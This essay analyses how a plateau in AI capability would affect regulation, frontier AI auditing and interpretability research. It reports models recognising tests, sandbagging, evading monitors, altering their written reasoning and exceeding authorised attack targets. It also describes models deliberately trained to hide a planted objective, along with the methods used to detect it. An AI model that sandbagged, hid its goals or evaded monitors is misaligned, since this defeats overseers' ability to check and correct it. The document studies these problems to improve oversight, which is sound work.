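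*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defines an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, puts the burden on people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking (through an emergency declaration, for example). The paper argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

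They argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep capable models out of circulation, a government would have to license new releases and restrict models that anyone can download, and it would have to demand more with each advance. They compare this with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

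Resilience would mean paying people to report security flaws, and using AI to look for flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few defenders of their own. Against biological attacks, it would mean screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures hinder attackers whether or not they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction, and they accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

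A plateau would strengthen the case against relying on restrictions on access to AI models. If the best models stopped improving, weaker models would catch up, and the restrictions would only have delayed wider access to the same capabilities. Defenders would also face attackers whose tools had stopped improving.

The case depends on the claim that defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is that programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and been free to download, yet have become core tools of defence. They concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. Software is also a favourable example for their argument, because a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, while a vaccine takes far longer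 to develop and distribute.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a value judgement. They give liberty its own weight instead of treating its loss as just another harm. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths could accept all their factual claims and still favour restriction if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe even slightly.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees that people who predict an unprecedented future should bear the burden of proof. But he thinks they rely too heavily on resilience as an answer to everything and say too little about the power of a few technology companies. Resilience would do little about that problem, and a plateau would not solve it either.

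*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a normal technology but says the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. People with incompatible forecasts can evidently support the same policies, so the popularity of those policies is not good evidence for a plateau.

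### The case for lighter regulation

A plateau might also persuade people that the danger was exaggerated and that governments should regulate AI less. O'Shaughnessy (2023) comes close to this position in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, but doesn't fully adopt it. He argues that forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate a trend that may not last. He also opposes requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced model, because small businesses and open-source developers would struggle to comply.

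But O'Shaughnessy wanted different regulation, not simply less. He criticised the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House because they covered only future models more powerful than the best current ones. That largely excused the companies from responsibility for unreliable products they were already selling. He thought talk of superintelligence was drawing attention away from privacy, fairness and civil rights.

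An exaggerated danger justifies lighter regulation overall only if the existing rules do little except guard against that danger, and if one judges unnecessary rules to be worse than missing ones. The first condition might hold for a licence required only for models more capable than the current best. On a plateau, almost no models would need such a licence. It would therefore burden almost nobody, so repealing it would achieve little, and it would be useful if progress resumed.

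A plateau near human level would show that people who predicted superintelligence by a certain date were wrong about the date, but millions of copies of a system as capable as a skilled hacker could still be dangerous. A plateau well below human level would be much better evidence that warnings about AI's dangers were exaggerated.

### Complacency and lost credibility

Leicht (2024) warns in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau would be a dangerous time for safety regulation. With few striking advances in the news, politicians would lose interest in new rules. Companies might press governments to remove existing ones in the hope of restarting progress. Politicians might also treat the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false, and then distrust both the policies those warnings supported and the people who gave them, even when those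 people proposed something new.

Leicht offers this as a likely mechanism and does not test it against past slowdowns. Some evidence suggests that opinion can shift this easily. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which they thought was at least partly due to disappointment with the model. They found this strange, since one product reveals little about AI's long-term path and their argument never depended on AI stalling. If a single release can have this effect, several years without much progress could have a far larger one.

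Leicht also expects a plateau to be temporary and the period after it to be risky, so political support for caution would be lowest just before governments needed it most. The risk comes partly from overhang. During the plateau, chips would keep getting cheaper and businesses would keep adopting AI, so the next advance could take effect quickly.

He proposes that advocates hedge their predictions and openly mention the possibility of a plateau, so that a plateau doesn't discredit them. He also proposes that governments give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, ideally with help from research organisations, nonprofits and evaluation companies. Regulators with good staff can then write new rules when AI changes, since a rule written for one kind of AI may be useless for the next.

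The advice on capacity is sound under most forecasts, and governments can follow it without being confident that a plateau is coming. But capacity needs funding every year, and the complacency Leicht describes would make that funding easy to cut. Governments should therefore set up regulators and protect their budgets while progress is still rapid. Advocates face a similar difficulty, because a hedged warning is less likely to discredit them later but also less likely to win support now.

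### Would warning signs come in time?

A policy of building capacity and responding to evidence works only if the evidence arrives early enough. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised this problem with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025. She asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if, in a trial, AI successfully talked random high school students through making smallpox, including how to get round the checks on DNA orders.

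Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, and preferred to tighten controls on the materials. When Cotra pressed him to suppose that the first test was already positive, he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause would not do so if freely downloadable models were about as good as the best ones.

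Cotra replied that if the trial took place in 2027, people might wish they had restricted downloadable models in 2025, when it could still have made a difference. Narayanan saw some value in keeping the option to restrict models open but doubted that it justified restrictions based on speculative risks. He thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they tried to impose them. He also argued that restrictions can make the world more fragile, because defenders learn from small attacks when weak models spread first, and they miss that practice if restrictions hold until a very powerful model escapes.

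Narayanan and Cotra's underlying disagreement is about how quickly dangers will emerge. Narayanan expected them to grow gradually, partly by default and partly because researchers can choose to measure them well. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the outside world would change little until very capable systems suddenly appeared. She also doubted that defenders could rely on AI to keep other AI in check, because misaligned systems might cooperate against people.

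A real plateau would ease Cotra's worry while it lasted. The smallpox trial could be repeated on much the same systems, and if the result was bad, there would be time to tighten the controls on materials. But outsiders would find it hard to tell her scenario from a plateau. If a company stopped releasing better models and kept its best ones for internal research, the public models would level off while the internal ones kept improving. Relaxing regulation in response would be a serious mistake.

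For that reason, the most useful point in the conversation may be one they agreed on. Cotra imagined outsiders being able to see how AI companies used their own systems, including whether AI was taking on the work of team leaders or moving large sums of money. Narayanan said such evidence would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported collecting it. Collecting it restricts companies much less than banning downloadable models does.

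### Recommendations that don't depend on a plateau

This agreement later grew into a longer list. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind *AI 2027* to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Their main shared recommendations are:

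- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers, give independent safety researchers legal protection and build up their own technical expertise.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment, including interpretability, but people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it.
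- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements that a company makes in secret by using AI to automate its own research.

This list includes auditing, interpretability and human oversight, but none of the five based it on a plateau. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The case for these safeguards is therefore much stronger than the case for a plateau. Expecting a plateau could still change the balance between them and other work, such as how much to spend on tests for today's systems and how much on methods for far more capable ones.

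Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about how far control can replace alignment. They think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A plateau near human level would postpone this disagreement without settling it.

Policy would also depend on where in the near-human range the plateau fell. The article calls AI with the abilities of top humans "strong AGI", and according to Asterisk, even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. If AI levelled off at the ability of an ordinary trained worker, their programme could apply largely as written. If it levelled off close to the best experts on most tasks, including learning and adapting to new situations, it would be near the point where they accept that their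 framework fails.

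## Auditing systems that stop improving

Auditors today usually examine models that developers will soon replace. If models stopped improving, evidence about a model could stay useful for years, provided that the model behaved the same way outside the tests and that the tools around it didn't change much.

### What auditors examine now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and to judge the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts would need deep access to the companies' unpublished information. At the end of 2025, almost no outside assessments met this description. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary customers, and they looked far more at what models could do than at how companies managed risk.

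The most thorough audits so far go roughly like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree which system and which risks to cover. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. The developer lets the auditor send requests to several versions of the model. The auditor can read the model's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
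3. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack software, and then tries to provoke failures that fixed tests would miss.
4. The auditor reads the company's safety documents and interviews key staff about who makes which decisions.
5. The company corrects factual errors in the draft, and the auditor issues a limited conclusion. For example, three weeks of testing might have turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

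METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits of this kind. Auditors still take much of what a company says on trust. An audit's conclusion can also be misleading about the developer even when it is right about the product, because companies run internal versions of their models, sometimes with wider permissions than the public ones.

### Why the findings expire

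Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, changed within weeks of the model's release on 3 September. By 22 September, according to the card's change log, OpenAI had added two related models, updated some of its alignment tests and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, to the card. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

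A corrected score changes what people know about a model, while new agents change what that model can do. A successor requires auditors to redo most of the technical testing, but evidence about how the company makes decisions stays valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the live product continuously.

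This schedule leaves little time for deeper audits. By Epoch AI's count, the median leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks. An audit that goes well beyond the five steps above takes months, so a better model would usually be out before the auditor finished. The findings would still help people who kept using the older model, but they wouldn't describe the most capable one.

### What a longer record can prove

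Suppose an auditor checks *n* cases of a system's work and finds no failures. If the system fails with probability *p* in each case, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*.

An auditor who checks 5,000 cases a week will check 35,000 in seven weeks, which gives a bound of about 1 in 11,700. In sixty weeks the auditor will check 300,000, which gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. The seven-week period is only an illustration, since an auditor can keep checking a model after a better one appears.

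Even with the longer record, a system that handles 10 million cases a day could still fail 100 times a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000. If attacks succeeded at the same rate, an attacker who made 100,000 automated attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the auditor would need 6,000 weeks, or about 115 years. A plateau would help auditors show that ordinary failures are uncommon, but it would not last long enough for them to rule out very rare disasters this way.

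The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The table shows how the 60-week bound would change if each one failed in a particular way.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Bound after 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The checked cases resemble real use | The auditor never samples a kind of task that makes up 1 per cent of real use | About 1 in 100 |
| The cases are independent | The auditor checks 30,000 tasks ten times each, and the system always repeats its first result | 1 in 10,000 |
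| The checkers notice every failure | They notice half | 1 in 50,000 |
| The system stays the same | The developer changes it after week 53, so only seven weeks count | About 1 in 11,700 |
| There are no failures | The checkers find one | About 1 in 63,000 |

A plateau mainly helps with the fourth assumption. It also gives auditors time to find out how people use a system and to train better checkers, but they would still have to do that work. Fixing a failure changes the system, so strictly the count should start again. In practice, an auditor could rerun the old cases and reasonably keep some of the earlier evidence if the fix had no side effects.

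The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Unlike ordinary customers, attackers search for the one request in a million that makes a system misbehave. A sample of ordinary work therefore reveals little about attacks, and auditors would still need people who try to break the system.

### From release tests to inspections

With fewer new models to test before release, auditors could work more like inspectors of aircraft or food factories. Brundage and colleagues already recommend borrowing from those industries. We infer from their argument that a plateau would make this easier for incident records, repeat inspections, standards and insurance.

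Incident records would become more valuable because systems would change little from year to year, so past incidents could help predict future ones, as near misses often do in aviation. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the technology reseller Carahsoft. But incident counts mean little without usage figures, which only the developers have. If reports double in a year while use triples, the system has probably become safer.

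Auditors would learn more from repeat inspections if models stopped improving. When the model is new each time, a change in score could come from the model, its settings or the test. If the model is the same, an unexplained change suggests that somebody altered the settings or that customers are using the system differently. A second auditor could check the first one's work on the same system. Auditors would still need new private test questions, because developers could train later versions on the old ones.

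Shared auditing standards take years to write, and a plateau would provide that time. Frontier AI auditing has no generally accepted criteria yet, and most developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately. But standard-setters could make today's immature methods permanent, and auditors could end up merely completing checklists. Long, stable relationships with developers might also make auditors less independent. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients, and AI auditors could face the same problem because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

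Insurers would benefit from stable systems because they set prices largely from past losses. If 50,000 businesses used the same system for a year and made 100 claims, an insurer could estimate the claim rate at 0.2 per cent, give or take about a fifth. It could then charge less for systems with good audits, as under a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company. This works only if losses are mostly independent of each other. One flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and a few years with few claims would be poor evidence of how large that loss could be.

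### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when someone is testing it, might behave well only during tests or deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, the auditor gets the same result that a safe model would give.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests can show misbehaviour, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If *r* is 90 per cent, sixty weeks of clean results support a bound of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no amount of testing gives a bound. A plateau allows more tests to accumulate, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share that the model recognises.

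Evidence from 2026 makes this a serious objection. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra, and warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. When its researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could sandbag undetected and could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage they had assigned.

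Reading the chain of thought is becoming a less dependable way to catch this. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes how OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test how well models could alter their written reasoning on request. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. When told that researchers were monitoring its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote far less, and some of its successful simulated attacks involved no written reasoning.

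Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions gave very different results. OpenAI built one after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other. According to Financial Express, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it less. After 100 runs without such an attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is still about 3 per cent.

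These results don't prove that GPT-6 Astra recognised OpenAI's test, because the two tests set different tasks, and in AISI's version the behaviour became much rarer once researchers spelled out that anything not listed was off limits. But an auditor who ran only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the new model was much safer than the old one, and running only AISI's would have led to the opposite conclusion.

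The problem of evaluation awareness seems to be getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biological tests, although an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology. thezvi suspects the model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. That is possible, but the two evaluators' tests may have measured different skills.

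OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, so they show that the model can evade but are much weaker evidence that it would choose to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that recognised the simulation might have received just as few.

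A plateau could make audits more misleading if people treated each further year of clean results as stronger evidence of good behavior. But it would also give auditors time to replace some staged tests with random checks on real work. Because that work is real, a model couldn't correctly identify it as a test. The model might still behave well only when it expects a check, but if it couldn't predict the checks, it would have to behave well all the time.

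Random checks have limits too. Reviewers can miss sabotage that looks like ordinary work, and ordinary work rarely gives a system the chance to do something catastrophic. To see how a model would act if it could copy itself or disable its monitors, auditors have to stage the situation, and a capable model may notice that it is staged. To learn how the model interprets the situation, auditors may eventually have to examine its internal workings.

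### A fixed model in a changing system

Even a fixed base model leaves room for non-model gains, which Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide by source.

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time for each task. One such technique raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, to about the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Small models could therefore catch up with the leading models even if the leading models stopped improving, and an auditor who examined only the leading models would miss this.

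Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate instructions and software that coordinates several copies of a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

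Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or a government's technical expertise. This makes it hard to measure, but it could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation.

They expect three more sources to matter later. Embodiment gives a model sensors and motors. Continual learning lets its weights change during use. Diffusion produces effects that appear only when many AI systems interact, such as a market crash that trading agents set off together.

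Even when the best systems overall had stopped improving, one bank or laboratory could make its own system much more capable or dangerous by connecting it to something new. An auditor therefore needs rules for when old findings stop applying. Goemans and colleagues recommend reassessing models after release as new techniques emerge, but they don't set out specific triggers for a new audit. Their categories suggest some:

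| Source of gain | Possible trigger for a new audit |
|---|---|
| Inference | Users can spend ten times as much computing time on a task as the auditor tested |
| Systems | The developer adds a tool that can spend money, run code or change outside records; or outsiders publish a setup that clearly beats the tested one |
| Assets | A customer connects the model to restricted data or specialised equipment |
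| Embodiment | Someone puts the model in control of a machine that can injure people |
| Continual learning | Answers to a fixed set of reference tasks drift past an agreed limit, or six months pass |
| Diffusion | The number of running copies grows tenfold, or most firms in a critical sector rely on the same model |

Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a system needs a new certificate. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade when those conditions change.

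Most triggers should lead to a partial audit. If an agent gains the ability to make payments, the auditor needs to test how it handles payments but has little reason to interview the company's board again. Goemans and colleagues point out that most products built on AI models don't extend what the best systems can do. Fully re-auditing each one would bring back the constant audits that a plateau was expected to make unnecessary.

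Responsibility is harder to assign. The company that adds a powerful tool is often not the company that trained the model, and may be far too small for the new audit laws to cover. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't see most of the changes people make to it, and withdrawing its certificate wouldn't stop people from using it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public benchmarks, code repositories and social media for new techniques, which would at least show when an old audit had come to understate the risk.

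One objection is that the base model still limits what tools can achieve. Big Sleep and similar systems relied on models at or near the frontier. If the base model's limit is firm, tools built on a fixed model should stop improving after some years, and new audits would become rarer.

### Which audit rules suit a plateau

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The costs are their own loose estimates.

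| Assurance level | Time and access | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; sampled training logs, safety records, staff interviews | Problems in systems that the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
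| 3, high | Several years; model internals, all relevant records, authority to look anywhere | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

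A plateau would help level 2 audits most, because an audit lasting several months could end while its findings still described the leading systems. It would also weaken the case for moving quickly to levels 3 and 4, since Brundage and colleagues argue that people who expect faster progress should want auditing to improve faster. But if an international agreement imposed the plateau, countries would need something like level 4 to check that nobody was secretly training a better model.

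Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

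That is close to level 2 in access to documents, but the audit may be narrower in scope. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader check on the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. On the narrower reading, a company with a weak plan could pass by following it.

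An annual audit is reasonable for checking how a company makes decisions, however fast AI is progressing. It is much less adequate for checking the models themselves when they are improving quickly. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about seven would do so between one audit and the next. On a plateau, the same model might lead for the whole year, and a single audit could cover it.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Its law, AB 1405, doesn't require any developer to have an audit, but it requires a public registry of auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, 2026). After that, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI. They must disclose the limitations of each audit, keep their records for ten years and not assign anyone who worked on the matter for the audited company in the previous 12 months. According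 to CIO Dive, a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. MLex (2026) quotes an analyst who sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

California's approach suits a plateau well. A ten-year-old record is still useful if it describes systems like those in use, and starting in 2029 is less of a problem if the systems of 2029 resemble today's. But the law leaves auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine, since it doesn't treat reasonable payment as a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund level 3 audits.

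The European Commission can investigate without waiting for an annual audit. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If these don't settle whether a company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these rules can be enforced from August 2026.

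The Commission can act case by case, so its powers suit both rapid change and a plateau, provided it has enough skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire experts and adapt to new kinds of model. That argument would be weaker on a plateau, because officials could learn one generation of systems thoroughly and examine it on a regular schedule without their knowledge going out of date every few months.

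The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are the clearest example of auditing based on the assumption of rapid change. Outsiders who work inside a company can follow training runs and release decisions as they happen, which is most useful when a finished product may be replaced within weeks. This arrangement resembles level 3, but Brundage and colleagues would also require the authority to examine anything, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body that reads the full reports. A voluntary promise guarantees none of these, and the company can withdraw it.

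If capabilities levelled off, evaluators embedded in an AI company would have fewer new models to track, but they could help establish whether progress had really stalled or the company was keeping better models secret. An annual check of documents could easily miss such models. Evaluators who could see how the company used its chips would be much more likely to notice a large undisclosed training run.

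## Interpretability research when models stop improving

An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could try to examine the model's internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei explains that this is hard because training a model produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. He hopes researchers will develop something like a brain scan for AI, which would very probably detect tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

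He described a race between this research and progress in the models it studies. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He proposed gaining time by restricting chip exports to China. If democracies led by a year or two, he argued, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

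On those dates, the scan would arrive at least three years after the systems that most need it, so a two-year lead wouldn't be enough. A plateau that began in 2027 would have to last three to eight years for the scan to arrive before it ended. Amodei doesn't discuss a plateau, and extending his argument to one assumes that interpretability research would continue at the same pace. It might not, because AI companies do much of the research and might cut it if investors lost interest.

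### What a stable target adds

Researchers can explain more of a model if it stops changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's research explains another 20 per cent of what matters about the current model, and that half of what researchers know still applies when a new model replaces it the next year. The explained share rises from 20 to 30 to 35 per cent, but never passes 40. In general, if researchers gain *a* each year and a share *k* carries over, the limit is *a*/(1 − *k*). If the model stays the same, everything carries over, and researchers explain all of what matters in five years. In practice, the last 20 per cent would probably be much harder to explain than the first.

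How much interpretability work carries over to a new model depends on the tool. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller machine-learning model that finds combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a single concept. Anthropic used one to find over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had an AI system label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so these features might cover about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet. Researchers have to find and label features again for each new model, which is expensive, so this work would benefit a lot from a plateau.

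Researchers would also have time to agree on what counts as an explanation. They disagree widely in the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. One commenter suggests that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replies that explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. A third doubts that these percentages measure understanding, because an apparently complete description can contain unexplained information in the exact values of its numbers.

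The benefit of a plateau also depends on what researchers are trying to do. Nobody has measured this benefit, so the estimates in this table are based on how each kind of work proceeds.

| Aim | Gain from a stable target | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a whole model | Large in principle, as findings accumulate | The number of concepts, and no agreed test of completeness |
| Detect one hidden property, such as a secret goal | Fairly large, as researchers can try a detector on many altered copies of one model | Real flaws may not resemble the ones researchers plant |
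| Monitor a system in use | Smaller: mainly a better-known rate of false alarms | The cost of checking every request, and evasion |

Efforts to explain a whole model would gain the most from a plateau but are the least likely to succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to problems on which it can test its methods now. The practical benefit of a plateau would therefore probably come mostly from better detectors.

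### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test a detector by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those biases while hiding its reasons. Four teams then investigated the model. Amodei, who appears to be describing the same exercise, says that multiple teams worked out what was wrong and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

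The original model's outputs sometimes revealed information about the biases. This happened in 1.2 per cent of attempts when Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who tried 100 times would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak, but would still have to recognise it.

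Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a version that was harder to catch. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, and trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases.
2. They sampled several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer those that exploited more of the biases.
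3. They had another AI system try to extract a confession, then trained the model to prefer the answers that concealed its objective.

Before the last stage, the model often confessed when questioned. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and the two indirect methods that had worked on the original model also failed. But a sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model added an unnecessary decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. Because these habits look unrelated, a shared internal cause is a useful clue.

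It is only a clue, however, because the same feature also responds to chemistry terms, and Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They did not run a new contest and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. The replication is stronger evidence that questioning can fail than that interpretability can replace questioning.

If models stop improving, researchers could repeat contests in which teams look for a planted flaw, using hundreds of altered copies of the same model. Some copies would need to have no planted flaw, because a team that knows there is something to find will keep looking until it finds something.

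### Words a model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. The lens estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change in *h* at one layer would change the numbers at the final layer, *h*′. They average this effect, ∂*h*′/∂*h*, over later positions in the text and over 1,000 sample texts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying *h* by *J* roughly predicts the final numbers, which the model's last step turns into a ranked list of words. The averaging separates concepts the model is generally disposed to put into words from those it happens to use in one sentence.

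In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the list at several layers, though the model never wrote it. The researchers could also change what the model reported. When they asked it to think of a sport, it answered "soccer", but after they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby".

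The lens also worked on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for an ordinary question like 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But Gurnee and colleagues were checking for those two words. Most of the others were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who didn't know about the hidden objective might have missed the two relevant ones.

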